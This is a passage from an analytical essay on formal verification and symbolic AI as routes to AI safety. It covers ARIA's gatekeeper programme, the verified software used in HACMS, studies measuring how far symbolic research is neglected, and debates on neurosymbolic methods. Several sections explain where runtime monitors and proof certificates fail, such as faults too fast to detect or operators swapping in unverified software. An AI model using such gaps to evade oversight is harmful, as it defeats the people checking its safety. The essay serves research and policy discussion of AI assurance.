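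Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are hard to write, and that a system that optimises strongly will tend to find the gaps in them. They suggest using AI to look for cases where two proposed specifications conflict, so that people can decide which is right. They add that most approaches to AI safety need some statement of what the system should do, and that regulators and the public can at least read and challenge a formal one.

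These are real advantages, but they do not answer the objection. People could read the household robot's goal, and the vase still broke. How much the objection matters depends on the field. Grid engineers have decades of experience with how grids fail, so their list of dangers is probably fairly complete, but nobody has comparable experience with an AI system that runs a company.

### Events outside the model

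Suppose the transformer's cooling partly fails, so that it keeps 90% of its extra heat. From 60 degrees, the temperature can rise to 66 and then to 71.4, which is above the danger level. The certificate is still a correct proof, but it applies only to a transformer with working cooling.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor to compare the real system with the model while it runs. In the model, the temperature never exceeds 60, so a reading of 66 shows that something is wrong. If a backup controller then cuts the load to zero, the next temperature is at most 0.9 × 66 + 2 = 61.4, which saves the transformer. But if the cooling fails completely, the temperature can rise from 60 to 72 in one step, before the monitor detects anything unusual.

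The guarantee was always conditional on the model being accurate, so it is sensible to monitor whether it is. Some critics say that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need a monitor, which is unfair for that reason. But relying on a monitor makes the system's overall safety depend on faults developing slowly enough to notice, an assumption about the world that no proof can establish.

It can also be hard to tell whether the machine in use is the one the proof describes. A dishonest operator could present a valid certificate but run different software. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware could help, but inspectors would have to trust the hardware. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for the programme from May 2026, lists this among its open problems.

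In 2024 some critics objected that AI would make formal methods practical only once it was far more capable than people, which would be too late. This objection is now much weaker, because language models have become good at writing formal proofs. They have made less visible progress on modelling the physical world, which critics considered the hardest part.

### The programme changes course

Dalrymple's unusually ambitious political aim was to convince scientists around the world that developers could get much of the benefit of advanced AI while using it only inside systems with guarantees. He used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that rival developers might all agree to this restriction if the transition took less than 15 years and the restricted AI provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

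The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. For the machine-learning part, ARIA paid a few teams to develop proposals, then offered an £18 million grant to one organisation, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

It never awarded the grant. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each new frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop immediately, and they did.

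ARIA later dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications, such as grids. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a more fundamental reason. The programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which would have left room to offer it more safely through gatekeepers. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

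Ammann's plan moves the £18 million to the tools. It says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely", and it aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

The change of course is poor evidence about whether gatekeepers work, because ARIA stopped before anyone had tried one on a real grid. It is better evidence against the political hope that developers would accept slower, more restricted AI, as Dalrymple needed them to. They released more capable general models faster than he had expected.

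The existing projects have mostly produced groundwork. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on tools lists 22 theory projects, on subjects such as probabilistic certificates and languages for combining models. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of these projects, published a paper in April 2026 on building stability proofs for large systems from proofs about their parts.

For one application, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, mathematically modelled the processes they described, and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to test them. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries with learning agents. Grid operators will not currently adopt these agents because the agents lack safety guarantees. These projects have clarified what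 a gatekeeper would need, but ARIA has not announced a gatekeeper that controls a working system.

### HACMS and verified software

Cybersecurity suits formal methods better than biology does. A program is already a formal object, and an attacker on a network can affect it only by sending data. HACMS, a project of the US military research agency DARPA, also set a precedent by developing secure software for vehicles. Kathleen Fisher, who directed HACMS, now runs ARIA.

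HACMS used seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers had proved that the code does exactly what its specification says. This proof rules out many common security flaws, such as writing outside the memory a program is allowed to use. It also means that one program cannot interfere with another unless the system's designers have permitted it.

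The project hired professional attackers to test the result on real vehicles, including a helicopter that could fly with or without a pilot. In one test, the attackers started with full control of an unverified part of the helicopter's computer, which handled the camera. They could crash that part but could not reach the flight controls from it. This test is more convincing than an attack from outside, because it assumes that some of the software will always be insecure and checks whether the damage can spread.

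The proof did not cover the camera software and could not show that the helicopter would fly safely. It also assumed that the processor worked as described. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity, lists attacks that such proofs also leave out, including tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, and tampering with software before it reaches the user. ARIA cites estimates that attacks that proofs could prevent account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cybercrime, so most of the cost would remain even if all software were perfect.

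The other limitation was labour. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 350 lines. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of this work. Dalrymple suggested that the first demonstration be a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

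ARIA has set aside £20 million for three to six teams to build verified software and one team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing a component and proving its security, and the attackers, who can watch the whole process, then have a week to break it. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose a harder target. ARIA included the attackers because a specification may be incomplete and its assumptions may fail in practice. Critics raised the same objections against gatekeepers, and the attacks will test them in every cycle.

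The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. According to the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is inviting further applications in quarterly batches and will name the first teams "in the coming months".

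## How far symbolic research is neglected, and whether that makes AI less safe

ARIA's cybersecurity teams will rely on theorem provers and specification languages, which come from a part of AI that most researchers do not work on. Supporters of such projects often argue that the field has neglected symbolic methods and that this makes AI less safe. Neglect alone does not show that AI is less safe, because symbolic methods might not have helped.

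### Counting papers

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) measured the influence of symbolic and neural-network research using Web of Science, a database of scientific publications. It found 65,522 publications that mention symbolic terms, such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "tree search", and 106,278 that mention terms for neural networks. It then compared how many publications from each group were cited in each period. Symbolic work took the lead in the early 1960s and clearly lost it in the mid-1990s, well before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012.

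The search terms for symbolic research leave out satisfiability solvers, model checking and heuristic search, so the count of symbolic papers is too low. Some papers may also appear in both groups, such as those on programs like AlphaZero that combine tree search with a deep network.

In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) counted words in the abstracts of papers posted to the AI section of the preprint server arXiv between 1993 and November 2018. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew most. Hao attributes the shift to the labour of writing rules by hand.

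Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used a larger set of preprints from the same server, up to August 2020. They identified the AI papers and sorted their content into hundreds of topics by which words tend to occur together. Topics typical of the server's AI category, which they describe as more focused on symbolic techniques, made up a shrinking share of the research, while topics from computer vision and language grew quickly. The category is only a rough stand-in for symbolic work, because it also includes reinforcement learning.

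They also found that the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017 on two of their three measures. People sometimes cite this as evidence that symbolic methods are dying out, but diversity and the symbolic share can move separately. One of the measures, the Rao–Stirling index, adds up

pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

for every pair of topics, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the topics' shares of the research and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, based on how often they appear in the same papers.

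Suppose a field is half symbolic and half neural, with a distance of 1 between the two. The diversity index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Symbolic work then shrinks to 10%, and neural work splits into three topics with 30% each, at a distance of 0.6 from one another and still 1 from symbolic work. The pairs that include symbolic work now contribute 3 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.09, and the pairs of neural topics contribute 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162. The total is 0.252, so the index has hardly changed although symbolic work has lost four-fifths of its share.

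*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines citations between AI and other fields since 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Rahwan, a member of the team, adds in a summary, *evolution of AI*, that AI now relies less on psychology and cognitive science. These results show how AI's links to other fields have changed, but they include no figure for symbolic research.

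All four studies end by 2020, before ChatGPT, so they cannot show how the rise of language models has affected the balance.

### A smaller share of a larger field

The number of symbolic papers can grow even as their share of AI research falls. In the data of Klinger and colleagues, 6% of the AI papers date from 2012 or earlier and 60% from after 2018. Suppose, for illustration, that symbolic work made up half of the early papers and a tenth of the recent ones. The early symbolic papers would then be 3% of the whole collection and the recent ones 6%, so researchers would have written twice as many in less than two years as in the two decades up to 2012. Some of this growth would only reflect more people posting preprints, but the symbolic research community could still have grown while its share of papers fell fivefold.

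The number of symbolic researchers affects whether anyone can maintain the tools, but their share of the field probably has more influence on which ideas reach the companies that build the leading systems. Companies account for about 10% of participation in AI research on arXiv, ten times their share in the server's other subjects. Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found company research less diverse on every measure. Company research also focused less on the symbolic-leaning AI category.

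Differences between individual organisations were less clear. When Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, adjusting for the number of papers each published, most estimates for companies were too uncertain to show a difference. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft, so company money alone does not explain the narrowing.

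### What researchers say they want

Many researchers think symbolic methods deserve a larger role. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, 67% of them from people who worked mainly in academia and 19% from people in corporate research. About 20% of respondents were students.

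Slightly over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning. One question asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques required to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said 50% or more, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less.

The majority is therefore roughly 160 people, about a third of everyone who took the survey. The people who chose these questions were not a random sample either, because 79% of them said reasoning was relevant to their own research. It is also unclear whether a percentage of techniques refers to lines of code, computing time, or the share of problems that a symbolic program solves. These measures would give very different numbers for a language model that writes proofs for Lean to check.

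The respondents did not necessarily want guarantees either, since only 37.4% said that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and 23.7% said it must use a formal system and a solver. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. These opinions are about what AI needs to become more capable, so they are weak evidence about safety. They also date from before language models reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad.

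### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's 2019 essay is the best-known defence of the shift. He argues that since the 1950s, researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods that exploit growing computing power have overtaken those programs each time. These methods include search as well as learning, and his chess example is the massive search that beat Kasparov.

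The essay therefore argues against hand-written knowledge, which is only one part of symbolic AI. The argument applies well to MYCIN's rules and Deep Blue's 8,000 features, but poorly to a SAT solver, which contains no knowledge of airlocks or computer chips and can use extra computing power to tackle larger formulas. Sutton himself draws a wider conclusion, telling *Nature* in 2025 that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", in an article reprinted by Scientific American as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*

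Critics reply that the strongest chess program, Stockfish, still combines a network with an explicit search. They also point out that data can be scarce, as well as computing power. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. The example favours her method, because the scenes contain simple objects and the relations between them are easy to define. But many real tasks lack data, and Sutton's history is mostly about tasks with plenty of it.

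Luck may also have contributed to deep learning's success. Klinger and colleagues describe a "hardware lottery", in which a method wins because suitable hardware happens to exist. Graphics processors, developed for video games, turned out to be good at training neural networks. Success then attracted investment, data and software, which made neural networks still more attractive. In economic models, researchers in this position crowd into the leading technology even when society would benefit from continued work on an alternative.

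Both explanations can be true. To tell how much each one matters, we would need to know how good symbolic methods could have become with similar investment. The geometry results suggest that neglect caused part of the gap, since a few people with a laptop improved the symbolic baseline within months. Symbolic methods have not made comparable gains with photographs or ordinary conversation.

### AlexNot

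*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) also tests what symbolic methods can do with few resources. Its program, AlexNot, uses no neural network. It attempts the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

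AlexNot looks for a program that compresses the examples, or describes them as briefly as possible. If every "after" grid is a mirror image of its "before" grid, the single instruction "mirror left to right" reproduces the examples and also works on new grids. A program that lists the colour of every cell would reproduce the examples too, but it would be long and useless for a new grid. AlexNot finds short programs with an evolutionary search, which varies its candidates and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas, such as movement and counting, guide the search.

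AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per puzzle. They describe the score as on a par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. However, those entries were tested on private puzzles, whereas anyone can study the public ones while developing a program. The leading language models of 2026 score several times higher on ARC-AGI-2 than AlexNot. They cost far more to run, and their official scores come from another set of puzzles, so an exact comparison would mean little.

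Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. They take this as evidence that the two approaches work better together. This is reasonable evidence, although combining almost any two solvers with different weaknesses tends to help.

The puzzles suit a symbolic program because each grid is already a table of symbols, so the program doesn't have to interpret a camera image. AlexNot's score is still surprising for an untrained program, and people can read every rule it finds. But it fails on most of the puzzles, and its developers say they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

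### The case for a symbolic alternative

Neglect would matter most if explicit methods could have led to a safer kind of general AI. Barták (2026), in *On Trustworthy, Explainable, and Verifiable High-Level Autonomy via Hierarchical Planning*, argues that neural networks share the faults of older AI programs. He says they are brittle, make strange mistakes, depend heavily on their training data, offer no guarantees, and produce results that are hard to explain. He believes symbolic models can still help make AI trustworthy and recommends work on hierarchical planning.

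A hierarchical planner uses written methods to break a task into smaller ones. For a hospital robot, "serve lunch" might become "fetch the tray", "check the patient's diet" and "deliver the tray". The planner breaks these down further until only basic actions remain. An engineer who wants to know why the robot opened a cupboard can trace the action back to the task it served. If every method for serving lunch includes the diet check, the planner cannot leave it out to save time.

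People have to write all these methods, and Barták's ultimate goal is for programs to construct them from data instead. That would save labour but provide less assurance, since a learned method might omit the diet check.

Belle and Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that scaling up networks will not be enough, citing persistent problems with reliable reasoning in large models. In his essay on the Tufts robot study, Marcus says he would rather see society spend its next trillion dollars on new hybrid approaches than on language models. He expects hybrids to generalise better and use less energy, but calls them a starting point and "not a panacea". His case is mainly about reliability. Greater reliability would reduce accidental errors, but a system with a badly chosen objective would also pursue it more consistently.

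Klinger and colleagues argue that if the dominant technology turns out to have a serious defect, a field that has kept alternatives alive can switch to one of them. This is a good reason for some investment in symbolic AI, even if it is no better than the dominant technology. But an alternative has to be usable when it is needed, and no symbolic system could currently take over most of what language models do.

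In a forum discussion titled *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, one participant writes that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. The same person calls the lack of safety research on such designs a big mistake and suspects that people find the problem too intimidating. These views are consistent, because if few people have looked for a safer design, their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

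### Reading a very large symbolic system

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, goes further in an essay titled "Deep learning systems are not less interpretable than logic/probability/etc". The blocks example shows why this might be true. People understand on(C, A) partly because they know the English word "on", but the name is only a label to the planner, and p17(C, A) would work equally well. A network with three units would also look easy to understand if someone had labelled each unit helpfully. Comparing a small, well-labelled symbolic model with a large, unlabelled network is therefore misleading.

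A large symbolic knowledge base is hard to inspect even when its symbols have good names. The Cyc project's knowledge base holds more than 25 million axioms. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person about 35 years of full-time work, and that person would still not know what follows from combining them.

Hybrid systems can also remain partly opaque. The person who started the forum discussion suggests HOUDINI, which searches for programs built from neural networks. Such a program might apply a recogniser to each of a hundred photographs and add up the results. A reader can see that the program counts something, but what it counts depends on the recogniser, which is as opaque as any other neural network.

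Marra and colleagues accept such conditions. They consider a neurosymbolic system interpretable by design only if its symbolic reasoning has limited complexity and its symbols have the same meaning in the network as they do for people. The explanations from such a system faithfully describe its symbolic steps, but not how the network arrived at the symbols.

But a program can check symbolic steps that nobody has time to read, as Lean's kernel does with long proofs. Wentworth's argument is therefore a convincing reason to doubt that people could understand a very large symbolic AI, but it casts much less doubt on whether a program could check what the AI does.

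### Checkers and the people who build them

Neglecting symbolic research could also do harm by slowing the development of tools for checking neural networks. These tools are useful even if no symbolic system ever competes with a language model, so most of the objections above don't apply to this argument.

More money would not solve all the problems. Some certificates require adding up the probabilities of every case that satisfies a formula. Marra and colleagues note that doing this exactly is #P-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient general method. More research seems likelier to help with other problems. Marra and colleagues want researchers to work out when guarantees about the parts of a system extend to the whole, including the neural network, the symbolic tools and the ordinary software around them. The deadlock on Deep Space 1 and the collisions that Bak and Tran found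 both arose where guarantees about the parts did not extend to the whole. A company that solved the general problem could not keep most of the benefit to itself, which is a standard reason to expect too little private investment.

There is less evidence about expertise. AAAI reports that more AI researchers now work in companies, which raises questions about whether universities can keep students and recruit faculty. But none of the publication studies counts how many people can write a good specification or maintain a theorem prover.

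The history of neural networks suggests that a neglected idea can survive in a small community. According to Cardon and colleagues, symbolic researchers mocked and ostracised neural networks for a long time. One researcher they interviewed recalled a 2012 meeting where a neural network's success at image recognition stunned the audience. Someone asked Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, whether the models differed fundamentally from his work in the 1980s, and he replied that they were "exactly the same".

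Neglect may harm checking tools more than it harmed neural networks. Old network designs were still usable when faster computers arrived, but a specification has to be updated as the system it describes changes. Within two years, the Remote Agent's code had grown beyond what had been verified. An expert in aircraft also can't simply take over a specification for a hospital.

### How symbolic research could add to the danger

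Symbolic tools can also make AI systems more capable. Marra and colleagues suggest that building solvers into neural networks could let the networks solve problems too complex for any human. They present this as an opportunity, but someone who fears AI will become too capable would see it as a risk.

The same program can help both sides of a conflict. Suppose a security engineer describes a company's computers in logic and uses a solver to check whether an outsider can reach the customer database. If the solver finds a route, she can close it. An attacker with the same description would get the same route and could use it. The engineer has an advantage only if she runs the solver first or knows the system better.

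Proof checkers are less obviously dangerous, but developers use them in training. Lean checked whether AlphaProof's attempts had succeeded, so no human had to grade them. Better proof checkers could therefore speed up progress in mathematical reasoning, and perhaps in other skills that depend on it. A participant in the forum discussion says that people who launch start-ups to build general AI by other methods are simply adding to the risk.

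Symbolic research projects differ in how much they contribute to AI capabilities and to safety. A fast general-purpose planner mainly makes an agent more capable. A specification of how a power grid must behave adds little to an AI system's abilities, but nobody can check the system's decisions without one. Funders who care mainly about safety therefore have a reason to prefer specifications to planners and other solvers, although many projects need both.

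### Language models that write rules and proofs

The labour of writing everything down used to hold back symbolic AI, and language models now do much of that work. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat described asking GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's formal language. The result looked impressive, but when the team read it closely they found that GPT-3 had written that the date was touching the object. By 2026, language models were writing planner heuristics with machine-checked proofs, and action models that worked on robots.

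Marra and colleagues say that symbolic methods are already central to the leading models, which call solvers and proof checkers while answering questions and learn from them in training. Scientific American reports that Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, found that the number of papers on neurosymbolic AI rose sharply from about 2021 and showed no sign of slowing by late 2025. Symbolic research even benefited when ARIA dropped its machine-learning grant, because the agency moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

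But a language model that calls Lean uses the results of earlier research, which does not by itself fund new research. Some of the rise in neurosymbolic papers may come from people putting a fashionable label on work they would have done anyway. In 2025, AAAI described formal reasoning as considerably less in vogue than generative AI, and in 2026 Barták still described the mainstream as mainly deep learning, judged by the number of people and papers.

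Some leading researchers also remain opposed to neurosymbolic approaches. LeCun has called them "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. A common form of this objection is that training adjusts weights by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight affects the error, but a logical rule is either satisfied or not, so it has no useful gradient.

Marra and colleagues reply that only the network needs gradients. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits as 3 and 8, but they must add up to 10. The network gave the first digit a 60% probability of being 3 and 30% of being 2, and the second a 50% probability of being 8 and 40% of being 7. A solver compares the pairs that add up to 10. 3 and 7 have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and 2 and 8 have 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The solver chooses 3 and 7, and the network then trains on these labels in the ordinary way.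 This removes the technical objection, but the solver's guess may be wrong, and the network would then learn the wrong digits.

People clearly use symbolic tools more than they did a few years ago. It is much less certain whether research on the tools themselves is recovering. A count like Klinger and colleagues', covering the years since 2020, would help to settle this.

### Whether to redirect research

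*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a white paper from the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that represents computing researchers, argues for exploring other approaches to AI. The consortium reports that panellists discussing the paper agreed that universities and government programmes must play a central role in risky, long-term research. The paper's list of promising directions also includes quantum AI and AI that complements human thinking. A general argument for diversity supports all of these directions, so symbolic research needs a more specific argument to get priority.

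The practical objection is that research money may not change what companies build. Another participant in the forum discussion points out that developers of a safer design would still have to overtake well-funded competitors or persuade them to adopt it. The participant suggests developing a new method just far enough to show that it works, is safer and would cause only a modest delay, then looking for ways to get the leading companies to use it.

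A checker is much easier to adopt than a complete replacement for language models, because a company can add it to a system it already has, as AWS's customers do. Marra and colleagues similarly advise universities against trying to outdo industry with a single spectacular application, because companies have far more data and computing power. They recommend foundational work, tested on realistic applications to expose its weaknesses.
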